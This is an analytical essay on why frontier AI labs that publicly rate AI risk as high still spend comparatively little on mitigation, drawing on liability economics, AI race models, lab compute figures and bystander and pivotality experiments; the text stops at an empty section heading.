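# Why organizations that believe AI risk is high still underinvest in mitigation

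## What the gap is and how it might be explained

Frontier labs are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose AI models are among the most capable. Several of their leaders say publicly that their product could cause a catastrophe. These leaders also decide how much staff, money and computing power to devote to preventing one, and critics argue that the amount is far too small for the danger the leaders describe. The belief-action gap is the difference between what an organization does about a risk and what its stated estimate of that risk would justify.

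Anthropic is a clear example. In September 2025 an interviewer asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, for his "p(doom)", the probability that AI destroys humanity. Amodei said he hated the term but put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Anthropic later measured its computing use for the week of 13 to 20 July 2026 and found that safety work took about 6% of the computing power used for research. Gan (2026) uses this figure to calibrate an economic model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Safety headcounts also seemed small to Olson (2026), who wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the investment in safety roles looked like "a rounding error".

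The 25% and the 6% measure different things. Amodei was talking about the whole future of AI, whoever builds it, while the 6% covers one input, compute, at one company for one week. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic also cautioned that safety research usually needs less computing power than frontier training, so the compute share is a poor measure of total effort. A 25% risk also does not imply that any particular share of the budget should go to mitigation.

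How much mitigation spending a high risk estimate justifies depends on how fast spending lowers the risk and whose losses the firm counts. Let *p*(*m*) be the probability of catastrophe when a firm spends *m* on mitigation, and let *L* be the loss the firm takes into account. Another dollar is worth spending as long as it lowers the expected loss by more than a dollar, that is, as long as −*p*′(*m*) × *L* is greater than 1. Amodei's 25% is a value of *p*, which doesn't determine either *p*′(*m*) or *L*. Much of the argument over the labs is about those two quantities.

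Mitigation means any work or restraint meant to make harm less likely or less severe, including research, testing, security, monitoring, and delay. The share of compute spent on safety captures only part of this. A lab that holds back a finished model for two months adds nothing to its safety-research budget but may give up a great deal of revenue. Mitigation is also hard to separate from ordinary development, since a technique that makes a model easier to steer may also make it a better product. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried to draw the line for a scheme that would limit how much compute labs spend on making models more capable. Because a lab under such a limit would have reason to relabel capabilities work as safety, they prefer to err on the side of counting harmless work as capabilities work. A lab that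 reports its own safety share and wants to look careful has reason to do the opposite and count borderline work as safety.

### Whose belief it is

Saying that an organization "believes" AI is dangerous is shorthand for a claim about its people or its documents. It may mean that the leaders say so. Low spending is hardest to square with their statements because they control the budget, though what they say in an interview doesn't commit them to anything. It may also mean that the staff hold the view. But if a company's researchers expect disaster and its directors do not, the company has an internal disagreement, and its low spending may simply reflect the directors' opinion.

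Or it may mean that official documents state the risk, but Anthropic's documents rate that risk as low. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, Anthropic judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It published a second company-wide risk report on 14 August 2026. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings (roughly, a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend where much is at stake) from "very low" to "low".

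"Very low" and 25% can both be honest estimates, because the reports assess existing models and Amodei was guessing at where the technology ends up. The gap between belief and investment is much smaller if the reports, rather than the interview, represent the firm's belief. Some gap remains even then, because by Anthropic's own account its present effort would not be enough for the models it was planning to build. In the Mythos Preview report, it wrote that it would have to speed up its work on mitigation to keep risks low, and that the errors it had found in its training, monitoring and security reflected a standard of rigor too weak for more capable models.

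### Too little by which measure

Underinvestment means spending less on mitigation than a named yardstick requires. The yardstick matters because a firm can pass one and fail another.

The narrowest measure of underinvestment is the firm's own interest. A catastrophe would wipe out the owners' shares, and lesser accidents bring lawsuits and lost customers. By this measure, a firm underinvests when it skips precautions that would have paid for themselves.

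Society's interest in preventing an AI catastrophe includes the losses of everyone outside the organization. Economists call harms to people outside a decision externalities, and this one would be extreme. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, bases an estimate of justified spending on the value people place on avoiding small risks of death. By that measure, avoiding a 1% risk of dying is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger falls within the next two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how effective the spending is. In Jones's fuller model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios, even with no weight on future generations.

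The two measures can differ widely. Suppose a lab is worth $500 billion to its owners, and a precaution would reduce the chance of human extinction by one in ten thousand. That reduction is worth $50 million to the owners financially. At Jones's valuation, it is worth $1,000 to each person, or about $340 billion across the population of the United States alone. If the precaution costs $1 billion, rejecting it serves the owners' financial interests, even though its benefit to the US population would be about 340 times its cost.

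*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) goes further. In its model, a planner acting for all of society would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the risk, even at a probability of about 1%, which the AI researcher Yann LeCun, a well-known skeptic of doom, would grant. The paper calls actual underinvestment "colossal". But the calculation compares a risky future with one in which the money makes abundance certain, so it gives the most that eliminating the risk would be worth, not the amount that would be well spent. Neither calculation shows how much of society's spending a single lab should cover.

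The third yardstick is the firm's own promises. It is the easiest to apply because it requires no estimate of *p* or *L*. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent systems, over four years. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a safety framework, meaning a published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, described the policy's original core as a pledge to stop building if the company believed its tools had exceeded its ability to control them.

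A firm can also meet this standard by weakening its commitments, which does not reduce the risk. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and several of its reviewers share that concern, but Anthropic does not dispute that it changed its policies. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei defends the changes as necessary for flexibility.

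### Why a sincere firm might spend too little

Diffusion of responsibility is the weakening of each person's or group's sense of duty to act when others could also act. A product manager can assume that the safety team would object to a dangerous release. The safety team can assume that the executives have weighed its warnings, and the executives that the board or a regulator would step in. None of them has to doubt the danger to make these assumptions. Responsibility can also be diffused across organizations. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes it as spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users. That passage is about legal liability. Spreading liability this way creates conditions in which people at a lab could feel less bound to act, but it does not prove that they do.

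Incentive timing is the mismatch that arises when the burden of prevention falls now and the benefit comes later, often to someone else. A safety test delays a launch this quarter. The disaster it averts might have come years later, under other managers, and nobody gets a bonus for preventing it. Bengio and colleagues list delay among the features of a harm that give private firms less reason to prevent it. The legal analysis *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that managers at AI firms probably put short-term revenue growth ahead of long-term safety, and that many of these firms are start-ups quickly running through their cash. On this account, the result is a "we'll deal with it when we get there" approach to catastrophic risk. The mismatch can even lead a firm to act against its own interest. An owner who plans to hold shares for twenty years may want a safety test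 that a manager with a two-year horizon skips.

Signalling is about what outsiders can infer from an act. A statement of concern proves little because it costs nothing to make. Economists call this cheap talk. A costly signal shows real commitment because it would be too expensive for an insincere actor to copy. A reputation for being careful can help labs with recruits, customers and legislators. A lab that spends for its reputation will put the money where outsiders can see it, and may underfund equally useful work that they cannot see. Compute is one input that outsiders could in principle check. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic calling it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and development. A published compute share is therefore better evidence than an interview, but a lab that wants to look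 careful also has more reason to raise it for show.

Commercially costly steps can also count in a lab's favor. In October 2026 Amodei answered a critic, Nathan Calvin, by listing steps that he said were "very costly to us commercially", including strict filters against biological misuse and Anthropic's refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that the steps came at substantial cost, but thinks that other considerations forced the company to take several of them, in which case those steps reveal little about what it would do by choice.

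### Why the gap might not be what it seems

The competing explanations either deny that the firm is failing to act on its belief or deny that it has the belief.

One explanation is that competition makes restraint pointless for a firm acting alone. Bengio and colleagues observe that a lab that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious one. The stronger claim is that the delay would also hardly change *p*, because a rival would train the same model a few months later. Anthropic gave this explanation some support in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, where it published its compute figures and wrote that it would expect them to shift if labs coordinated on slowing down. That support is limited, because the statement did not commit Anthropic to anything.

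Amodei argues that Anthropic can pull the whole industry toward safer practice, and can do so far better at the frontier than behind it. If he is right, money spent on staying at the frontier is a form of mitigation, and part of the gap disappears. But this argument would justify almost any amount of spending on capability. It needs evidence that rivals do copy the safer practices, and that the benefit outweighs the harm from faster AI development.

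There would also be no puzzle if extra safety spending had low returns. If the field is short of good ideas or experienced people, doubling the budget may add little safety, and a firm that expects disaster could reasonably decline to pay for work that would not prevent it. Gan includes a mild version of this in a model of a lab racing through a dangerous period. Half of what the lab learns about safety at its reference level of effort needs no dedicated compute, and the rest has diminishing returns, so doubling the share of compute spent on safety from 5% to 10% raises the rate of learning by only about a fifth. Even so, when the starting risk of catastrophe is 25%, shifting compute from customers to safety, with the emphasis on early work, cuts the risk to 14%. More safety work can therefore be well worth doing even when returns diminish steeply. This result depends on how productive safety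 research is assumed to be. Gan sets that productivity by treating a forecasting group's risk judgment as the effect of a twelve-month pause, and acknowledges that this choice makes the research productive.

The stated belief may also be insincere. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, accuses Anthropic of having marketed itself with a "veneer of safety" that it is now dropping. In a milder version of this explanation, only some people in the firm hold the belief, and they don't approve the budgets. Amodei's 25% and the risk report's "very low" answer different questions, so the contrast between them doesn't show insincerity. Amodei had also given the 25% figure before, according to Axios. A fair test would be to ask the same person the same question in front of investors, regulators and colleagues.

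Each explanation predicts something that an outsider could look for:

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | More action where one named person must answer for the risk | Labs with a named responsible officer do no more than labs without one |
| Incentive timing | Cuts to safety work near launches and fundraising | Effort holds steady through both |
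| Signalling | Spending on what outsiders can see | Large spending that a lab keeps to itself |
| Competition | Promises conditional on what rivals do | A lab stays lax with a long lead, or after rivals agree to slow down |
| Low returns | Money is not the bottleneck | Safety teams shelve promising projects for want of staff or chips |
| Insincerity | Risk estimates that change with the audience | The same estimate in private as in public, backed by unforced sacrifices |

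More than one of these explanations can be true of the same lab, and some observations fit two of them. If a lab shortens its testing just before a launch, and a competitor has just announced a release, timing and competition explain the cut equally well. The same cut before a funding round, with no rival release expected, would be better explained by timing. Conditional promises are also ambiguous, since a lab would make them if it sincerely thought restraint by one lab alone was useless, or if it never expected the condition to be met.

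## Economic models of why a firm spends too little on a risk it believes in

A firm can believe its own risk estimate, reason correctly from it, and still refuse a precaution whose benefit to society far exceeds its cost. Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion has a product with a 10% chance of causing $100 trillion of harm, and a $20 billion program would cut that chance to 9%. The program would reduce the expected harm to society by $1 trillion, fifty times its cost. But the firm can't lose more than the $1 trillion it is worth, so the one-point reduction would save it at most $10 billion in expected losses. Since that is only half the program's cost, the firm declines.

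Once the harm passes $1 trillion, its size doesn't affect the firm's decision. The firm's 10% estimate of the risk doesn't matter either, as long as the program lowers the risk by one percentage point whatever the starting risk. The estimate does matter if the program instead removes a tenth of the risk. The expected saving is then $10 billion for a firm that puts the risk at 10% and $25 billion for a firm that puts it at 25%, and the second firm would fund the program. So a strong enough belief can make some programs worth funding, and a firm that holds such a belief and still declines must have some other reason.

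### Firms that could never pay for the harm

The example is one case of a problem that Shavell (1986) analyzed for accidents in general in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A party is judgment proof when it can't pay in full what a court orders it to pay. Shavell points out that an injurer with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000.

A firm can lose at most its assets, so if the harm would be larger than that, the firm uses a smaller loss *L* than the whole harm to society when it decides whether another dollar of mitigation is worth spending. It therefore stops spending sooner than society would want, and a firm with few enough assets spends nothing on mitigation.

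Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million of assets and a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. The utility may spend too little on safety, and it may also build a plant it should never have built. The trillion-dollar firm is in the same position. On average, its product does $10 trillion of harm but costs the firm only $100 billion, so the firm will launch it for any gain above $100 billion.

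MacMinn (2002) notes in *On the Judgment Proof Problem* that Shavell treats care as effort rather than money. The program does cost money, but a firm that goes bankrupt would have lost the $20 billion anyway, so the program's expected cost is slightly less than $20 billion. Without the program, the firm's expected worth is 90% of $1 trillion, or $900 billion. With it, the expected worth is 91% of $980 billion, or about $892 billion. Declining the program still leaves the firm about $8 billion better off.

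Whether the firm runs the program can depend on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less than due care. Suppose a court would accept the program as due care. Skipping it then exposes the firm to an expected payout of $100 billion, while running it removes the liability, so the firm should spend the $20 billion. Shavell finds the judgment-proof problem less severe under negligence for this reason. But the negligence rule helps only if both the firm and the courts survive the disaster. If the disaster destroys the firm, the owners lose their $1 trillion whether they were careful or not, and the program again saves them $10 billion.

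Insurance has the same limit. A fair premium for full cover would be $10 trillion, ten times what the firm is worth. Even where cover is affordable, Shavell shows that a firm that cares only about average outcomes won't buy it, because part of the premium pays for losses the firm would never have borne. Governments can require insurance or a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such rules can keep out firms with low assets that ought to operate, and that compulsory insurance improves care only when insurers can observe it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* is more optimistic about frontier AI because insurers have no competing research programs to protect and would enforce a minimum standard. That standard could be well above what labs choose on their own. But insurance couldn't make anyone bear a $100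 trillion loss, since an insurer can't lose more than its assets either.

### Five years and a rival

If the harm would come in five years rather than immediately, and the firm discounts future money at 10% a year, the $10 billion saving is worth $6.2 billion today. At 20% a year, it is worth $4 billion. A society that discounts at 3% still values its $1 trillion gain at about $863 billion. The firm's higher discount rate therefore widens the gap, but by much less than the limit on its losses, which cuts its benefit a hundredfold.

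Now suppose the program also delays a launch, and the delay lets a rival take business worth 3% of the firm's value, or $30 billion. The program now costs the firm $50 billion for a benefit of $6.2 billion, and no plausible change to the discount rate would make the program worthwhile to the firm. The firm counts the whole $30 billion as a loss, although most of it is a transfer to the rival's shareholders and not a loss to society.

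### The race to build AI first

The $30 billion was an assumption, whereas *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, derives how much safety competitors give up when they race each other. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

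A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. Here *e* is "enmity", or how much the team minds losing. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. All the teams know these payoffs, so nobody in the model doubts the danger.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing to another team is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cut also raises the chance of disaster by *ε* if the team wins, which happens one time in *n*. These effects balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so each team chooses

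*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or complete safety if that number is above 1. With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and five teams choose one fifth. The 1/*n* is diffusion of responsibility in arithmetic form. A team among five expects to lose four times out of five, and in those cases its own carelessness would have harmed nobody.

Knowledge makes things worse. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut safety to make up for their weakness. When everyone's capability is public, what matters is the leader's margin *Δ* over the runner-up. The leader can afford a safety level of *Δ*/*e*, because at that level the runner-up would have to take so much risk to overtake that it prefers to lose. A narrow lead leaves room for very little safety. With *μ* = 2 and enmity at its maximum of 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

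| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability counts for much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many opponents.

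The percentages are illustrative, since Armstrong and colleagues did not fit *μ* or *e* to any industry. The model assumes that all teams have the same enmity and that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit, although some safety work makes a product better. Each team chooses only once, so it can't respond if a rival slows down. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that disaster hits all firms equally in the model, because everyone's payoff is then zero. The model leaves out the public, so even the safest outcome for the teams may be too risky for everyone else.

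### Whether others would stop

Whether rivals would keep racing if one firm stopped, as is usually assumed, depends on what they can see and how they respond. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a full pause to a sprint. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms face a chance of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

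The results depend on how dangerous it is to be above the threshold. An outcome is stable if neither firm could do better by changing course alone. If the danger is low, only racing is stable. At intermediate levels, racing and pacing can each be stable, so two firms with the same beliefs may end up in either. If the danger is high, only pacing is stable. The firms in this model care only about profit, and that is enough to make them slow down in this case. Faster progress in safety research and more patience also favor pacing.

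It is therefore hard to explain low mitigation by competition alone. A lab that believed the danger was very high, and expected its rivals to share that belief, should find pacing in its own interest. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that can hide its newest capabilities until release can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, which makes pacing harder to sustain. Transparency helps in this model because firms can see a rival speed up and respond. It hurts in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where teams choose only once and use what they know about a rival's capability to decide how much safety to sacrifice.

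Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gets a race even at a 75% chance of catastrophe. Three labs each choose a constant share of compute for capability research and hold safety research at 5%. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three are worth, and arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize. Gan asks how much danger an extra month of delay must remove before a lab will accept it. Danger here means cumulative hazard, the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period. A racing lab accepts the month only if it removes at least

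*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* the monthly discount rate, *κ* how much the contest rewards an early arrival, and *π* the prize's share of what the industry is worth at the end.

With three labs and a discount rate of 0.25% a month, the term *Nr* is 0.75%, three times the discount rate, because each lab's speed endangers all three labs but each lab counts only its own loss. The contest adds about 7.5%, bringing the hurdle to 8.3%. A common rule that set one pace for everyone would lower the hurdle to 0.25%, since some lab wins the prize whatever the pace. The racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, this takes 69 months and the chance is 6%. In a milder case, where racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the common rule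 lowers it to about 4%.

Gan's calibration assumes that racing labs put 50% of their compute into capability research, then sets *κ* to the value that produces 50%. It therefore shows how large the reward for being early would have to be to explain the race if the other assumptions hold, but it doesn't establish from data that the contest is that strong. The labs in the model also can't adjust to each other over time, which rules out most of the mutual restraint in Fudenberg and Koh.

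Gan's model can also be used to test the argument "if we stop, others will not". When one of the three labs cuts capability research almost to zero, its rivals cut theirs from 50% of compute to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, so stopping alone is not futile, though it achieves only about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule would. This result depends on each lab contributing a third of the industry's hazard. If the danger depends only on the most advanced system, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, stopping achieves nothing while an equally advanced rival continues.

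A less careful rival can make restraint harmful. Suppose the trillion-dollar firm's program cuts its own risk from 10% to 9%, but the delay gives a competitor a one-in-ten chance of displacing it, and the competitor's product has a 20% chance of disaster. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 9% + 0.1 × 20%, or 10.1%. The program would make the world slightly more dangerous, and a firm that counted all of society's losses would be right to reject it. If the competitor's risk were also 10%, the program would reduce the overall risk unless displacement were certain. A lab that uses this argument to defend its pace therefore has to show that its competitors are more dangerous than it is and that it has a real chance of losing to them if it slows down.

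### Why the fear of death may not be enough

Limited liability protects shareholders' other property but not anyone's life, and executives who expect an AI catastrophe presumably expect to be caught in it. This objection is stronger than it appears in the simple example.

Suppose the $100 trillion disaster would kill everyone. An executive with $5 million of the firm's stock loses $50,000 if the firm funds the program, their share of the $10 billion net cost. The program also lowers the executive's chance of dying by one percentage point, which is worth $100,000 at Jones's valuation, so the executive should want the program. In this example, anyone who values their own survival more than their stock should vote for it. A founder with $50 billion of stock has a harder choice, though billionaires may well value their lives at more than that.

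Competition can reverse that vote. If the delay also shifts $30 billion from the firm to a rival, the firm's net cost rises to $40 billion and the executive's share to $200,000, twice what the added safety is worth to them. The executive has even less reason to delay if the rival would build the same system anyway, because the risk of death is then the same whoever builds it, and delay only changes who gets the profit. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) builds this into a model of the race to artificial general intelligence in which the catastrophe, however large, does not affect either side's decision to move first.

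The cancellation is exact only if a firm's restraint leaves the total risk unchanged. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that cuts safety raises its own chance of losing everything, and it accepts the extra risk because it values the better odds of winning more. So a self-interested executive might fund mitigation, depending on how much danger it removes and how much business the firm would lose. Experiments on shared risk test whether people make this trade.

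### How much spending would be right

None of this would matter if extra mitigation achieved nothing. Jones makes the condition explicit. In his model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction. At the best level of spending, the ratio of mitigation to consumption equals the product of three quantities:

- the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1%
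- the remaining risk of extinction
- the value of remaining life, in years of consumption.

For a rough lower bound, Jones takes 0.01, 1% and 180, which gives 1.8%.

The best amount to spend is much higher in the full model. In its baseline, the risk is 1%, and spending could eliminate at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of the total risk. Even with such weak returns, the best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk only from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, where a small risk was combined with ineffective spending. In the baseline, the best amount also falls to zero if mitigation is five times less effective.

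Under this formula, the low-returns objection is serious for someone who puts the risk of extinction at 0.1%. For someone who puts it at 25%, the formula calls for some spending unless mitigation is about 75 times less effective than in Jones's baseline. That person can doubt a particular research program, but would have to be extraordinarily pessimistic to conclude that no mitigation is worth paying for. This conclusion applies to society as a whole, because Jones's model has no firms. He does expect that AI labs left to themselves would produce an inefficient outcome, since so much of the harm falls on others. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes.

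Gan models compute allocation within a single lab. A regulator divides the lab's compute among capability research, safety research and customers, starting from shares of 50%, 5% and 45%. The regulator tries to minimize the chance of catastrophe while ensuring that customers lose no more than 11.5% of the value of their services during the dangerous period, or about two months' worth. If the regulator takes the extra compute for safety from customers and holds the new shares constant, safety research gets 14.8% and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%.

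Better timing lowers it further, to 51%, for the same loss of services. The lab gives safety research more than a third of its compute at the start and cuts that back to 5% by the halfway point in capability. Early research does more good because its findings protect every later, more dangerous stage. It also takes less away from customers, since the lab has less compute and weaker models to offer them at that point. A lab that plans to increase its safety work once its models become dangerous would be doing the opposite.

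The regulator could also take compute from capability research. That gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate, but it delays better models and the compute that customers would get once the research is finished. Gan finds that the choice depends on how much delay each cut causes, how much safety knowledge extra compute produces, and how quickly customers' gains from more compute diminish. The compute should come from capability research if that research uses more than about 64% of the lab's compute. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that more safety compute there should come from slowing capability research. The 73% includes free users and internal use, so the share spent on research could be below 64%.

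In Gan's model of competing labs, even a common rule would not slow anyone down if safety research taught nothing, because slowing down would only lengthen people's exposure to dangerous systems. Mandatory safety spending helps in the model, but it is a poor substitute for delay. At the assumed productivity of safety research, raising the share that every racing lab spends on safety from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, and the labs offset part of the benefit by racing faster.

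The allocation model can't explain why a lab would choose 5%, because the lab in it has no goals and does what the regulator decides. The model of competing labs holds safety spending fixed, so it explains only their speed. Gan notes that if those labs could choose their safety share, they would move compute from customers into safety, because serving customers earns them nothing in the model. Real labs need that revenue, so the model leaves out one of the most obvious reasons to spend less on mitigation.

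### What an outsider could infer

Together, the liability example and the race models show that a firm can believe a risk is high and still spend too little on it without being irrational or lying. But they can't show that this happened at any actual lab. A firm that privately put the chance of disaster at zero would also turn down the $20 billion program and say that its competitors left it no choice, so an outsider can't tell from the refusal whether the firm believes in the risk.

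A costly signal could separate a sincere firm from an insincere one. The economist Michael Spence set out the condition for this in 1973, in a model where job applicants use education to prove their ability. A degree can prove ability only if it is harder for less able people to get. For a lab, let *B* be the value of being believed. An act separates the two kinds of firm when

cost to the sincere firm ≤ *B* ≤ cost to the insincere firm.

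Suppose that *B* is $30 billion and that delaying a finished model costs either firm $20 billion a month in revenue. The sincere firm also values the reduction in danger at $8 billion a month, so its net cost is $12 billion a month. To be believed, an insincere firm would delay for up to a month and a half, and a sincere firm for up to two and a half months. Only the sincere firm would accept a two-month delay, so a delay of that length is a costly signal that proves sincerity. Both firms would accept a one-month delay, so it wouldn't distinguish them, even though it costs $20 billion in revenue.

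The difference in cost between firms matters, but it can have causes other than concern about the danger. A firm with a long lead loses less revenue from waiting, so it might wait two months without caring about the danger. An act that the law requires, or that pays for itself, doesn't distinguish firms that care about the danger from those that don't.

Signalling also limits how long the sincere firm delays. It needs to delay only slightly longer than a month and a half to prove its sincerity, even if the danger warrants a year. If outsiders can't see the delay, the firm gains no trust from it and loses a net $12 billion a month, so it has no reason to delay at all.

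## Experiments on shared responsibility and shared risk

Experiments show how people actually respond to a shared danger, while economic models show how self-interested people would respond if they calculated correctly. In some experiments, researchers tell participants exactly how likely a loss is and what it costs to prevent, so doubt about the danger can't explain why someone fails to act. Researchers can also change how many people are able to act while keeping everything else the same.

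### When someone else could help

For *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Darley and Latané invited 72 students at New York University to discuss college life over an intercom. Each student sat alone in a room and took turns speaking with the other participants, whose voices were recordings. One recorded speaker said he was prone to seizures. When his turn came again, he stammered, choked and begged for help, and after about two minutes the sound cut out. The students couldn't talk to the other listeners or find out what they were doing. Darley and Latané timed how long each student took to leave the room and report the emergency.

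| Other listeners, as the student believed | Students | Reported before the sound cut out | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Everyone who believed they were the only listener eventually reported the seizure, but only 62% of those in the largest group did. The students who stayed in their rooms were worried. Many had trembling hands and sweating palms, and they often asked whether the victim was all right. Students in the larger groups also said the other listeners hadn't affected their behavior, although the comparison shows that they had. People at an AI lab could likewise be worried, do little, and be wrong about why, so asking them whether they feel responsible wouldn't be enough to establish the reason.

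But the victim needed only one helper. If five listeners each have a 31% chance of reporting and act independently, the chance that at least one reports is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%, almost the same as for one listener alone. The victim mainly lost time, since a lone listener had about a 50% chance of having reported by 45 seconds, while nobody in the groups of five would have done so. A company where any worried employee could halt a dangerous release would be similarly protected by having many employees, though the halt might come slowly. It would lose that protection if many people had to agree to a halt.

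Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, reviewed many later studies and confirmed that people are less likely to help when others are present, but found the effect weaker in dangerous emergencies. Fischer had found the same pattern in an earlier experiment in which a man became violent toward a woman. When the man was small and thin, 50% of participants sitting alone went to help, compared with 6% of those sitting with someone else. When he was large, the figures were 44% and 40%, according to the British Psychological Society.

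The finding about dangerous emergencies probably applies better to an AI system that is visibly out of control than to a risk that builds up over years. The violent man was an obvious danger. In the seizure experiment, 26 of 65 students said they hadn't known exactly what was happening. A lab deciding on next year's safety budget is in a similar position to those students, so fear of an AI catastrophe may not overcome diffusion of responsibility there.

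### When one refusal is not enough

One helper could save the seizure victim, but one cautious lab can't keep a dangerous technology out of the world if another lab is willing to build it. Falk and Szech (2017), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, created a similar situation with mice. They offered 124 people €10 each to agree to the gassing of a healthy young mouse, and 46.0% agreed. Another 128 people made the same choice at the same time as seven others, with eight mice at stake. Anyone who agreed received €10, and a single agreement was enough to kill all eight. This time 58.6% agreed, and every group lost all its mice. (The mice were surplus laboratory animals that the laboratory would otherwise have killed, as participants learned afterward.)

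Falk and Szech explain the difference with a simple condition. Let *u* be the value of the money to a participant, *c* the moral cost of causing the deaths, and *p* the chance of being decisive, which here means the chance that the other seven all refuse. The participant takes the money if

*u* > *p* × *c*.

A person can therefore care deeply about the harm and still take part in it when *p*, their chance of being decisive, is small. For every ten percentage points higher that participants estimated *p*, they were about eight points less likely to accept the money. Some may have lowered their estimate to excuse themselves, but uninvolved observers of a similar experiment gave much the same estimates as the participants. A minority ignored *p* altogether, and about 18% of those who thought they had no chance of being decisive still refused the money.

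The mice died mainly because one agreement was enough to kill them, rather than because people in groups felt less responsible. If each person in a group of eight had refused as often as people deciding alone, which was 54% of the time, the group would still have spared its mice only 0.7% of the time (0.54⁸ ≈ 0.007). For AI, this means that the outcome depends heavily on the least cautious lab able to build a dangerous system, even if nobody at the other labs feels any less responsible.

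Falk and Szech repeated the experiment with a choice between keeping €10 and giving €15 to a charity for children with cancer. Among people deciding alone, 39.7% kept the money. In groups where one person keeping the money cancelled all eight donations, 58.3% kept it, and every group lost its donations. The share keeping the money rose by another 12.5 percentage points when the groups played again, but hardly changed among people deciding alone. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) reported the mouse result again in the journal version of the study.

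In another version, people chose one after another and could see the earlier choices. When nobody before them had taken the money, 32% took it. Once somebody had, about 95% did. Labs also watch each other, so a lab may be most likely to abandon restraint just after a rival has. But in the experiment, the first person to take the money destroyed the whole donation, so later takers did no further harm. A second reckless lab has less of an excuse, because it may add to the danger from the first.

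Falk and Szech advise organizations to hold individuals responsible and not to leave decisions to groups in which one member's support is enough to bring about the immoral choice. That advice can work inside a company, but it doesn't help with the same problem between companies, where no one can assign responsibility.

### The collective-risk game

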